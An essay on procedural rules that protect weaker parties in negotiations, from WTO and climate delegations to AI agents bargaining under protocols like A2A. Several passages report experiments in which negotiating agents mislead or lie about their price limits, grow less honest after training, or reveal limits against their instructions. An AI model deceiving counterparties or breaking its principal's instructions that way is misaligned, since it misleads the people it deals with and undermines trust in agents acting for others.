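Negotiators often work on the principle that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. Suppose a small state would lose 4 from stricter patent rules but would accept them in return for textile exports worth 6. If the patent clause becomes final before the textile talks begin, the large state has little reason to open its textile market in return. Under the principle, the small state can still withdraw its patent concession.

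The same principle lets a strong party reopen a clause that a weak one thought it had won. It also pushes the real decisions to the end, when small delegations are most tired. In the WTO's Doha Round, it held back gains for the poorest members. A 2011 attempt to settle a few of their requests early failed when members couldn't agree on what else to include.

### Two delegates in Bonn

Klöck and Castro counted delegates from 112 small countries at 54 climate meetings between 1995 and 2019. The average delegation had four people before 2008 and 12 from 2008 on. Most of the growth came at the big annual conferences, where the later average was 18. The later average was five at the working sessions between conferences, where officials do much of the technical drafting. Guinea, which was slightly too large to be included in the count, registered 398 people for the Paris conference and sent two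 to the next working session in Bonn.

On average, 27 of the 112 small countries missed a working session entirely and 13 missed an annual conference, although almost all of them attended the most recent conferences. In a survey of island negotiators that Klöck and Castro cite, two thirds felt that missing some of the annual conferences had hurt their negotiating position "a lot".

These numbers measure presence rather than influence, and Weiler found no separate benefit from a larger delegation in the Cancún results. Some listed delegates never negotiate because they handle protocol or talk to the press. A rule that brings in more delegates may therefore be necessary for weak parties but not sufficient.

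Even a delegate in the right room may lack instructions. More than half of the negotiators who answered Jones and Deere Birkbeck's survey said they heard back from their capital only sometimes, rarely or almost never. One negotiator in Geneva said his positions came from his own experience, not from his government. Slower talks would help such delegates only if somebody at home used the extra time to answer them. An AI agent briefed for five minutes has a similar problem, so a pause between rounds helps most when the agent can ask its principal a question.

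### Inside the WTO's green room

In the WTO's "green room" meetings, the director-general or another chair invites a few dozen delegations at most to work out a compromise, then brings it to the full membership. Organizers like this method because more than a hundred delegations can't edit a text together.

Small members objected because they could neither attend nor find out in time what had happened. At the Seattle meeting in 1999, African ministers complained publicly that organizers had shut them out, and said they could not join a consensus under those conditions. The meeting collapsed, though the large members also disagreed with one another. The formal veto gave the excluded countries some power to punish their exclusion, but only at the end, when they could block the result and no longer improve it.

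In 2000, the chair of the WTO's General Council set out guidelines for small meetings. Members should know about meetings in advance, interested members should be able to make their views known, nobody should speak for another member without its agreement, and the organizers should report back quickly. The growth of blocs changed the meetings more than the guidelines did. According to Deere Birkbeck and Harbourd, the green room once included only a handful of developing countries, each attending for itself, and later made room for representatives of blocs. This meant that a country with only two officials in Geneva could have a spokesperson in the room.

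Deere Birkbeck and Harbourd note, however, that many other small meetings still lack such broad representation, and that some blocs do a poor job of telling their members what happened. AI agents can form a green room in seconds by opening a private channel. Banning these channels would also stop weak blocs from holding the caucuses they need. A platform could instead require that every party receive any text from a private meeting, along with a list of who took part, a fixed time before a vote.

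### When the talks run past the last flight

The final meeting of the 2011 climate conference in Durban ended 36 hours late. When a meeting runs over, large delegations can work in shifts, but a delegation of three has to stay awake. Some delegates from poorer countries leave early to catch their flights. Consensus counts only objections from delegations in the room, so a delegation that has left can no longer block a decision.

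A quorum, the minimum number of parties that must be present for a decision, offers some protection. The last session of the 2024 UN biodiversity conference in Cali ran overnight into Saturday morning, and so many delegates left that the meeting fell below its quorum. The chair had to suspend it before governments had decided on funding. They finished the work in Rome in February 2025. The quorum delayed the funding decision by almost four months, but it meant that parties whose delegates had gone home could still take part.

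An AI agent with a two-dollar spending limit must stop negotiating when the money runs out, and a richer opponent can prolong the talks until then. A protocol could guard against this by treating an agent that has stopped as absent rather than silent, and by preventing a deal from closing without it. Nobody has reported testing such a rule. Because it would let any agent block a deal by disappearing, it would need a time limit after which the absent party gets its fallback.

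### The advantage of answering first

Speed matters on AI platforms, though it rarely does among diplomats. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors, asked the businesses' agents about prices and services, and paid for one of the offers they received. Customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first.

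The advantage of making the first offer depends on the model. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the least affected, choosing the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third's 13.3% of the time, a 4.5-fold difference. An offer's arrival time mattered much more than the business's position in a list. When the stronger models saw three identical businesses in one set of search results, they chose each about equally often.

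The paper's abstract describes this as an advantage of speed over quality, which is a little stronger than the choice rates support, because an agent loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers. Another experiment in the same market gives better evidence of harm. When customers' agents received 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted a poor offer because it came early.

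Researchers do not seem to have repeated the timing test on 2026 models, but related tests suggest that the order in which information arrives still matters. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) studied ten recent models that had to choose between conflicting answers. When the models searched for evidence step by step, swapping the first two kinds of results changed the choices of nine of them, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. When they received all the full documents at the start, order had a detectable effect on only one model. The models also had different amounts of evidence in the two conditions, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

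When all the options appear together, most current models compare them. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models chose hotel rooms in New York. Five small models picked the first room listed 88 to 100% of the time, regardless of price, but the other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to differences between the rooms. Listing order can still matter a great deal when the options are otherwise identical. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), the first of several identical tools had a share of selections about 72 percentage points higher, although Claude preferred the second. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found that AI shoppers strongly favored early options.

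*MemoryArena* (2026) gives one example of an agent making a worse purchase by choosing too quickly. GPT-5-mini bought the first suitable moisturizer it opened, for 19.99 dollars, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash looked at the others and found a better match for 13.45. The weakest buyers probably lose most from a race to answer first, as do small sellers that can't afford fast agents.

### The first price on the table

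Opening prices can also affect the outcome of a negotiation between two agents. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino and colleagues had agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, warranty and delivery date. Each agent had private weights for how much each term mattered. In 123 deals for the same type of car, the final price depended strongly on the first price proposed, and only weakly on the weight the buyer or seller gave to price.

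Agents chose their own openings, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the opening price caused the result. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) provides stronger evidence because the researchers set the opening price. The final price was generally higher when a seller opened at 550 dollars for a camera instead of 520. The average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller did.

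*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in a house sale. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000, so the even split was $230,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. The table gives median prices in thousands of dollars, first when the parties could write freely and then when they could only exchange numbers.

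| Negotiators | Free text | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 230.0 | 230.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 228.5 | 228.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 226.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 225.0 | 225.0 |

The AI buyers typically opened at 225,000, and with two of the models the price stayed there, which gave the buyer the entire surplus. Some AI sellers helped the buyer by revealing their minimum early, against instructions. The models also failed to adjust properly when Shah and colleagues gave one side a better fallback or less time pressure.

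The uneven prices came from the roles, not from a capability gap, as in the self-play tests by Ríos and colleagues. These prices still matter for protecting weaker parties, because if an opening offer can pull the price to one end of the range between equally capable agents, a stronger agent can easily exploit that tactic. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't bargain better, but a sample of four small models is too narrow to show that.

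### Five candidate rules for AI agents

A protocol could require sealed first offers from both sides and open them at the same time, so that neither agent could react to the other's opening. In the earlier examples, the seller would accept 20 and the buyer would pay 40. If the buyer tends to start near whatever price it hears first, an opening demand of 39 could be expensive for it. With sealed offers, it would have to start from what it knows about the item and its own limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used simultaneous offers, so the format works for AI agents, but their matches were between copies of one model and can't show that it protects a weaker agent from a stronger one.

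Parties can still gain by exaggerating when offers are sealed. If the price is the midpoint between bid and ask, a seller who asks 30 instead of 20 gains 5 as long as the buyer bids at least 30. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied markets that pair participants according to the rankings they submit. Strategy-proof rules, under which nobody can gain by misstating their preferences, worked even better for AI agents than for people. Other rules were more vulnerable because the agents were good at finding ways to exploit them. By analogy, sealed offers should help a weak agent most when the rules also make honesty its best strategy.

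A waiting period before acceptance addresses the race to answer first. The platform would collect offers for, say, 30 seconds or an hour, and then show them all together, in random order because the smallest models might still pick the first offer in the list. Stock markets have a similar problem with traders who spend heavily to be a fraction of a second faster. In 2015, the economist Eric Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges process orders in batches so that tiny differences in speed no longer matter. The results on hotel rooms and the search evidence suggest that AI buyers would choose better with a waiting period, but they don't test a delay in a negotiation.

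Choosing the first proposer at random or by rotation would even out the advantage of going first over many deals, but a person who sells only one house may still be unlucky. The rule would probably do little to prevent or delay agreement. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agents reached a deal 98.4% of the time when the buyer proposed first and 99.4% when the seller did, in about three rounds either way. These figures don't measure how the agents divided the gains.

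Caps on rounds and message length are meant to protect an agent that lacks the resources for long talks or long documents. The house sale experiment partly tested limits on messages, and the result was discouraging because removing words altogether hardly changed the price. A cap might still help an agent that would otherwise have to read 300 pages, or one that is easily persuaded, but the experiment didn't cover either case.

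Caps on rounds can backfire if agents waste their turns. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) ran a market with 11 buyers and 11 sellers in which a random draw decided who could make the next offer. GPT-5.4 agents kept improving their offers by one cent and averaged only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round, while economic theory predicts six. They captured 36 to 67% of the available gains. Agents using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini traded more readily and captured 79 to 91%. Random turns did not stop the stalling, so a platform that caps rounds may also need a minimum step between offers.

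Equal computing budgets would stop a rich principal from buying more thinking time. Zhang and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reliably improve bargaining, but *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) found that it raised the profits of agents that set prices in a series of auctions. GPT-5.5 earned $941 at medium effort and $1,705 with more effort. However, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $2,570 at its own medium setting, so similar effort left a large gap between the models. A budget is also hard to enforce, since an agent can reason on a computer that the platform doesn't control.

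Of the rules listed here, only the order of proposals and the removal of free text have been tested directly in bargaining, and neither test measured what the rule does for a weak agent against a strong one. Related experiments support the waiting period, while the case for caps on rounds and equal budgets is mostly inferred from what happens to small delegations.

### Advisers for small delegations, scaffolding for weak models

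A procedure can help weaker parties keep up instead of slowing down stronger ones. The climate convention has a trust fund that pays for two delegates per country, and since 2001 a center in Geneva has given developing countries cheap legal advice on WTO disputes. Small delegations also bring in outside experts, such as academics and staff of campaign groups. Klöck and Castro found that these experts were most common in the delegations of island states and the least developed countries, and made up at most about 10% of industrialized countries' delegations on average.

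Experience can partly make up for a delegation's small size. Some of the most senior negotiators at the climate talks, who had attended almost every meeting since the start, came from delegations of only a handful of people. Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands spent heavily to send the same team each time. Average experience varies widely, though, because a two-person delegation loses half its experience when one person retires. Klöck and Castro also didn't test whether having experts or experienced negotiators led to better outcomes.

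The closest equivalent for AI agents is scaffolding, the extra software and instructions around a model that organize its work. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave models two such aids for negotiations from business-school courses. One tracked what each side seemed to know and want, and the other planned goals and tactics for each round. The table shows results from a job-offer negotiation over several issues, in which each model played both sides. A score of 1 means the two sides together created as much value as possible. Pairs of business students scored 0.874.

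| Model | Without scaffolding | With scaffolding | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 0.010 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 | 0.108 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 | 0.106 |

With scaffolding, three models that had scored below the students improved about ten times as much as GPT-5, which had little room to improve. These scores measure joint gain, so a weak agent could raise them without getting more for itself. When different models bargained against each other, scaffolding also narrowed the gaps between them, especially in negotiations with several issues, though GPT-5 stayed in first place. The narrower gaps are the most encouraging result for weaker agents so far, because they suggest that a platform could offer everyone the same aid and still help the weak most.

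Scaffolding also gives a model more to read and keep track of, and some of the weaker models made more mistakes with numbers when they used it. In negotiations over several issues, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculations that were right fell from 80% without scaffolding to 56.8% with it, and Grok 3 mini's fell from 80.6% to 62.5%. A separate calculator that checks each offer against the principal's limits might prevent the worst of these errors.

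The design of the aid also matters. Cosentino and colleagues tried a simpler one, which required agents to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Individual offers looked more sensible, but the deals were no more efficient. Among agents who knew each other's priorities, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%. This aid dealt with one offer at a time, whereas those in *PieArena* followed the whole negotiation. That may explain the different results, though the models and tasks also differed.

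Outside help can also compromise the party that receives it. Nine of the 18 small-state representatives whom Jones and Deere Birkbeck interviewed in Brussels relied on the European Union as a main source of information while negotiating with it. A quarter of the officials surveyed said that donors had more influence on their country's trade policy than any domestic group. Jones and Deere Birkbeck therefore recommend that donors send money through independent third parties and let governments choose their own experts. A tenant whose landlord offers a free negotiating agent should be equally careful, because the landlord's supplier would learn the highest rent the tenant could pay.

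## What still protects a weaker agent when only two agents bargain?

Most bargaining between AI agents so far has involved one buyer and one seller. Each can already veto a deal by refusing it, and neither has anyone to form a bloc with. The weaker agent still does worse, as the smaller model did in Project Deal.

The right to refuse protects a weaker agent only from deals that are worse for it than no deal. In the used-goods example, the seller will accept no less than 20 and the buyer will pay no more than 40, so a buyer who refuses a price of 38 gives up a gain of 2. A more skilled seller makes all its extra profit between those limits, so any further protection has to affect how the two sides divide the surplus.

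### Nine models and one supply contract

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* shows that many factors can change that division. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand will be about 80 or 40 units. The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

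The main block of 2,160 negotiations paired each model with a copy of itself. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and realized 95.4% of the possible surplus. All were instructed to refuse any contract that would lose them money, but the cheapest tier of models signed such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the top tier. Two older models that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for nearly all of these contracts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is in the same tier but can reason, signed them in 2.9% of its negotiations. Buyers made most of the mistakes, usually by overestimating their revenue. A buyer has to work out what uncertain demand is worth, while a seller only has to compare the payment with its costs.

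How the surplus was divided depended heavily on which company made the model. The table shows the buyer's percentage share when the three companies' top models bargained with each other and with themselves.

| Buyer | Gemini 3 Pro sells | GPT-5.2 sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 54 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43 | 38 | 66 |
| Qwen3-Max | 61 | 59 | 91 |

Qwen3-Max got more than any other buyer from each of the three sellers, but kept less than any other seller against each of the three buyers. A firm that uses one model for all its negotiations could therefore be strong in purchasing and weak in sales. Testing a model in the role it will play is a cheap precaution that requires no rule.

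*When LLM Agents Negotiate* concludes that a model's provider is a more reliable predictor of who gains than its capability rank. The evidence is incomplete because matches between providers used only top models, so no weak model faced a strong model from another provider. Within OpenAI's range, however, the stronger model took more whether selling or buying. GPT-5.2 kept 65% of the surplus when selling to GPT-5-mini and 52% when buying from it.

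Limiting the agents to numbers, without messages, didn't consistently protect either side. GPT-5-mini's buyer share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while results for Google's two better models shifted toward the seller. Five of the nine models showed no detectable change.

Patience had a larger effect. Each agent's instructions stated both sides' discount factors, which set how fast their profits shrank with delay. When the buyer's factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, buyers got 71% of the surplus. When the factors were reversed, they got 40%. The researchers could explain only 15% of the total variation, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained part. This calculation left out the provider.

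A principal can overstate its patience when instructing its agent. When a seller's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned the most on average if their instructions said 0.9. But the opponent was also shown 0.9 and had no reason to doubt it. For a real market, the safer lesson is that an agent shouldn't reveal that its principal is in a hurry.

### A check outside the model

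A short program can store the principal's limit and block the agent from accepting any offer that breaks it. An opponent can't persuade the program because it doesn't read arguments. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) used such a check in price negotiations between ten recent models. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss in 13 of its 270 negotiations with copies of itself, and the check blocked all 13. In 11 of them, the model's written reasoning had recommended rejecting the offer. One buyer valued an item at 41.40, calculated that paying 55 would cost it 13.60, and accepted anyway.

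That block ended the negotiation without a deal, although the seller's cost was 35 and many prices would have suited both sides. A better check would return the bad acceptance to the agent and let the talks continue.

Weak agents need the check most when they face strong ones. Bergemann and colleagues' test included negotiations in which no price could benefit both sides. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 2.3% of these on average, but in 11.5% when the buyer was o3, the strongest bargainer in the test.

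Software can also find out before the talks whether any deal is possible. In *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026), two agents encrypt their limits and jointly compute whether the limits overlap, without revealing them. This raised the success rate by 8% because the agents skipped hopeless negotiations. But an agent that could repeat the test with invented limits could work out the other side's real limit. If a seller's limit lies between $20 and $100, seven yes-or-no answers narrow it down to a range of less than a dollar. To prevent this, a platform would have to allow only one test per negotiation and hold each agent to the limit it entered.

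### Splitting the difference between sealed offers

Under a sealed-offer rule, each side submits a number that the other can't see, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The table shows what happens in the 20-to-40 example as the two sides exaggerate.

| Seller asks | Buyer bids | Price | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
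| 28 | 40 | 34 | 14 | 6 |
| 28 | 32 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 34 | 32 | No deal | 0 | 0 |

An honest buyer still loses to a seller who exaggerates, but the rule limits the loss. The seller has to add 8 to its ask to raise the price by 4, and it can't tell how much it can add before the deal fails.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out in 1983 how much rational parties would exaggerate. Suppose each side knows only that the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 60. In the best-known equilibrium, a seller with limit c and a buyer with limit v submit

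ask = 2c/3 + 15 and bid = 2v/3 + 5.

If the seller's limit is 20 and the buyer's is 40, the seller asks 28.3, the buyer bids 31.7, and they trade at 30. If the seller's limit is 30 instead, it asks 35 and the deal fails, even though a trade would have created a surplus of 10. Under these formulas, the parties trade only if the buyer's limit is at least 15 above the seller's.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the same year that no rule can save all of those deals. Their theorem applies when each side's limit is private, the two limits are independent, and they come from overlapping ranges, so that nobody can be sure a profitable deal exists. No procedure can then guarantee that every profitable deal goes through if taking part is voluntary, nobody subsidizes the trade, and both sides act in their own interest. A platform therefore can't promise two strangers a fair price, complete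 secrecy and no missed deals all at once. In the 0-to-60 case, the formulas above achieve about 84% of the possible gains, which is the most any rule can achieve.

AI agents have done well under this rule when they had several rounds to adjust. In a six-round test by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, where neither side knew the other's limit, each of the five models closed at least 97.5% of deals, and average prices differed from the midpoint by no more than about 10% of the surplus. The test was easier than the theorem's setting because the buyer's limit was always above the seller's. It also paired only equally capable agents.

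In a single round of bargaining, agents can miss many beneficial trades if they know too much about each other. Erdogan and colleagues ran sealed-offer auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 realized 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the others ranked, but 64.1% when they knew everyone's exact limits. With Grok 4.7, the share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. A seller who knows that the buyer will pay up to 40 may ask 39, while a buyer who knows that the seller will take as little as 20 may bid 21, so they don't trade.

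### Who should know whose limit?

Requiring both sides to reveal their limits might protect an agent that is easily fooled. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with one buyer and one seller taking turns over two, four or six messages. Depending on the test, each agent knew only its own limit, also knew that a profitable deal existed, or knew both exact limits. The last message could only accept or reject, so the agent that opened the talks also had the last chance to make an offer.

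Full disclosure often produced more deals on worse terms. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal by the Nash product, scaled so that an even split scores 1, a 70–30 split 0.84, and a 94–6 split about 0.23. When GPT-5.1 agents had four messages and learned the exact limits rather than only that a deal was possible, their agreement rate rose from 70% to 93.3%, but the average score of their deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24.

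The side with the last offer took most of the surplus. With two messages and full disclosure, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of it when they opened and 0.4% when they responded. With six messages, they got 74.5% and 32.6%, respectively. Longer talks helped most models, and at six messages seven of the ten scored better overall with full disclosure than with the hint that a deal existed. Grok 4.7 was an exception, as its sellers still took 98.7% when they opened.

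GPT-5.1 also tended to demand more at the end. With six messages and full disclosure, 17 of its 30 negotiations reached the final offer, and in 13 of those it raised its demand. A platform could end the talks at a random point so that no agent knows which offer is the last. Erdogan and colleagues didn't test this, but it would remove the moment when knowing the other side's limit is most valuable.

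Telling only the weaker side both sides' limits may not help it much. In two-message bargaining, sellers who alone knew both limits did better in all ten models if they opened. If the buyer opened, the seller could only say yes or no and had little use for the information, and sellers in nine of the ten models gained nothing or did worse.

Erdogan and colleagues also paired four different models with one another. When the surplus was small, full disclosure improved every pair's score, probably because it helped the models find the narrow range of workable prices. When the surplus was large, it lowered the score of every pair that included GPT-5.1. This supports telling agents that a deal exists, but revealing exact limits only when the range is narrow. However, the scores are averaged over both role assignments, so we can't tell whether the weaker model in a pair was the one that lost.

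### The advantage of not knowing

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the uninformed side got more of the surplus, the opposite of what bargaining theory predicts. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, buyers got 58 to 70% of the surplus, depending on the model. When only the buyer knew them, sellers got 62 to 68%. This is probably because an agent that doesn't know the other's limit opens with an ambitious number, and the informed agent moves its offers toward that number.

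In that experiment, both sides named a price at the same time in every round, so neither could make a final offer that the other had no chance to answer. The opener could make such an offer in the two-message talks run by Erdogan and colleagues. Knowing the other side's limit seems to help an agent mainly when it can also make the final offer, so a disclosure rule needs to fit the order of offers.

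Agents can't rely on each other to disclose honestly. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the informed agents' honesty from 0 to 4, and every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which means the agents were misleading but mostly didn't lie outright. Some did lie, including a Claude Opus 4.7 agent selling a loaf of bread, which claimed it couldn't go below $2.30 when its limit was $1.32.

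The uninformed agents scored 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity, on a scale where 2 means weighing claims critically. A false claim can also hurt the liar if the other agent believes it. In one negotiation run by Erdogan and colleagues, a seller with a cost of 22.40 said an offer of 25 was below cost. The buyer concluded the true cost was above 25 and could raise its bid only to 26, close to its limit of 26.60. The seller refused, and both got nothing.

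### Proof that a seller followed its own rule

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, as *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) explains. A seller could use one to prove that its price is at most 10% above its cost while keeping the cost secret. The system in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents* attaches a proof to every offer that it respects the sender's constraints, which takes 80 milliseconds on a fast device.

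Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, explains what such proofs leave open. Suppose a seller promises to leave each customer 20% of an item's value, and the buyer's principal insists on getting 20%. The two rules look identical. But the seller's agent estimates the value at 50 and charges 40, while the buyer's agent estimates it at 45 and will pay at most 36. The deal fails, even though the seller kept its promise and can prove it. In general, the two can trade only if

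(1 − s) × seller's estimate ≤ (1 − b) × buyer's estimate,

where s is the share the seller promises and b is the share the buyer demands. If both sides accepted a common estimate of 48, the price and the buyer's maximum would both be 38.40.

A proof that the seller ran its formula correctly also doesn't show that the inputs were true or the formula was fair. A seller could prove that it charged every customer 95% of what they were willing to pay. Xie cites a field experiment in which personalized prices raised a firm's expected profit by 19% over the best single price and cut its customers' total surplus by 23%, although most customers paid less.

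Xie's model predicts that proofs would let both principals relax their instructions. In one numerical example, the seller commits to restraint and the buyer lowers its minimum share from 25% to 5%. Xie has not tested this theory on AI agents. The model also implies that sellers may offer too little proof, because buyers get part of the benefit, so a platform might have to require proof.

### Reference prices and a human signature

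A public price history gives both sides a common estimate, but agents can ignore it. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, both agents could look up an item's highest and lowest past prices. Buyers' average share of the surplus still ranged from 11.6%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3, to 61.8%, when o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3. Since every pair had access to the price history, we can't tell whether the range would have been wider without it.

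A reference price protects much better if it is the only price on offer. Suppose a neutral party that knows neither limit names a price of 30, and each side can only accept or refuse. The buyer and seller in our example both accept. Their answers don't affect the price, so neither can gain by lying, and a better model has nothing to exploit. The weaker agent only has to compare one number with its limit. A price of 45 would prevent the deal, though, so the rule suits phones and plane tickets better than houses or custom software. It also gives a lot of power to whoever sets the price.

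Asking the principal to approve each deal gives limited protection. It would catch a car sold for one dollar, but Project Deal's participants rated the weaker model's deals as fair as the stronger one's, so they would probably have approved them. Approval might work better if the principal saw the going rate next to the offer. *Paying to Know* (2026) envisages an agent going back to its principal to relax a limit, but a skilled opponent can push the weaker agent into asking for a higher budget.

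### Teaching a weak model to bargain

Training has changed how the surplus is divided more than most of the rules above, though nobody has compared the two directly. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3 with 8 and with 14 billion parameters, to imitate negotiations that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had held with itself. When the 8-billion-parameter model was the buyer, its share of the surplus rose from 22.4% to 40.8% against GPT-4.1 and from 11.2% to 36.1% against o3-mini.

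This buyer also closed more deals than before. Its overall take against GPT-4.1, calculated as its share of the surplus times the fraction of profitable deals it closed, rose from about 12% to 28% of the available surplus. The larger model learned to hold out too long when selling, and its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Even if it had kept 68% of the surplus in each deal, the highest average for any trained seller in any price range, its overall take would have dropped from about 38% to 34%.

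Bergemann and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, in which the model practiced against GPT-4.1 and received a reward based on each result. This restored the deal rates but erased nearly all the gains in share. The reward for profit was zero for walking away from a bad deal and also for accepting a loss, so the models learned to close deals. When no profitable deal existed, the 8-billion-parameter model sold at a loss to o3-mini in 6.5% of negotiations, compared with 4% before any training. A penalty for losses might fix this, but the researchers haven't tried one yet.

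Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded a similar model only for its share of the surplus, which made it a much tougher negotiator. A trained buyer gained an extra 34 to 37% of the surplus. One trained seller averaged a price above the most the buyer should have paid, so buyers lost money on average. The trained agents also became less honest. The seller's honesty rating fell by up to 0.7 points on the 0-to-4 scale when it alone knew both limits.

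An automatic check would have saved those buyers from a loss, but the seller could still have charged them a price just under their limit. Even a small firm could probably afford to respond by training its buyer too, since each run took at most 192 hours of processor time. But when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both roles against itself, the price moved toward the seller instead of settling at the midpoint, and the agents closed fewer deals. In one condition, the total surplus they realized fell from 90% to 83% of the maximum.

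## Can these rules be built into the protocols AI agents use?

Software could enforce most of the rules discussed so far, but the messaging standards that commercial agents use contain almost none of them. Adding them is not very hard, but it is harder to verify each party's identity, get strong parties to take part, and hold them to what they sign.

### What the current standards do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a price database. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents from different companies work together. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card" listing what it can do, and other agents can then send it tasks. A task moves through fixed stages, such as submitted, working, input required and completed. The Linux Foundation now oversees both standards,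 and more than 150 organizations had adopted A2A by 2026, according to Albayaydh and Zhao.

An A2A message can carry an offer, but the standard has no rules on whose turn it is, when the talks end, or whether an agent may accept a loss. Two agents can follow the standard while one talks the other into paying 41 for something worth 40. Since version 1.0, agents can sign their cards, which makes them harder to impersonate but doesn't affect how they bargain.

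Payment standards add a little protection. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a user sign a mandate specifying what the agent should buy and how much it may spend. The same month, OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets a shopper's agent fill a cart and pay the merchant's prices. Neither protocol originally had rules for haggling. A signed spending limit blocks only purchases above it, and a seller who can read the mandate learns the limit.

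### Bargaining rules as message types

A2A allows extensions, and Albayaydh and Zhao propose adding bargaining rules as one. Their agents can send only an offer, an acceptance that names the offer it refers to, or a rejection that ends the talks. Their checking program, which sends back any message that breaks a rule, lets through valid messages that look like mistakes, such as an offer worse for the sender than its last one, and attaches a note. (A real platform should show that note only to the sender, since it would tell an opponent that the agent may be confused.)

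To test this, Albayaydh and Zhao had two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other valued them the opposite way. Splitting both goods evenly gives the pair 300 points, while giving each agent all of its preferred good gives 400. Each of two Meta models bargained with a copy of itself 30 times under each set of rules. In the table, efficiency is the pair's points as a percentage of 400, and the spread is the standard deviation.

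| Model | Rules | Reached a deal | Average efficiency of deals | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Message types | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Message types and checker | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Message types | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Message types and checker | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

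The rise in deals is smaller than it looks. Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three failed conversations and found that their scoring program had missed real agreements in two of them, so the true deal rate is near 97%. The checker nearly halved the spread for that model, but the change for Llama 4 Scout is small enough to be chance. The smaller model's efficiency stayed close to the 75% that an even split gives, so the rules made the talks more orderly but did not lead the agents to the better trade.

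These results don't show whether such rules protect a weaker agent, because both sides always ran on the same model. The checker also can't detect manipulation in a valid message.

A second experiment shows that even a well-designed rule needs a competent agent. Three agents bid for one item, which was worth 40, 65 and 90 to them. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Because the winner's own bid doesn't affect the price it pays, bidding what the item is worth is always best. When Llama 4 Scout had the value of 90, it bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. It still won every time, but an agent that bids 100 for something worth 90 would lose 5 if a rival bid 95. A platform could avoid such mistakes by entering the principal's valuation as the bid instead of letting the model choose it.

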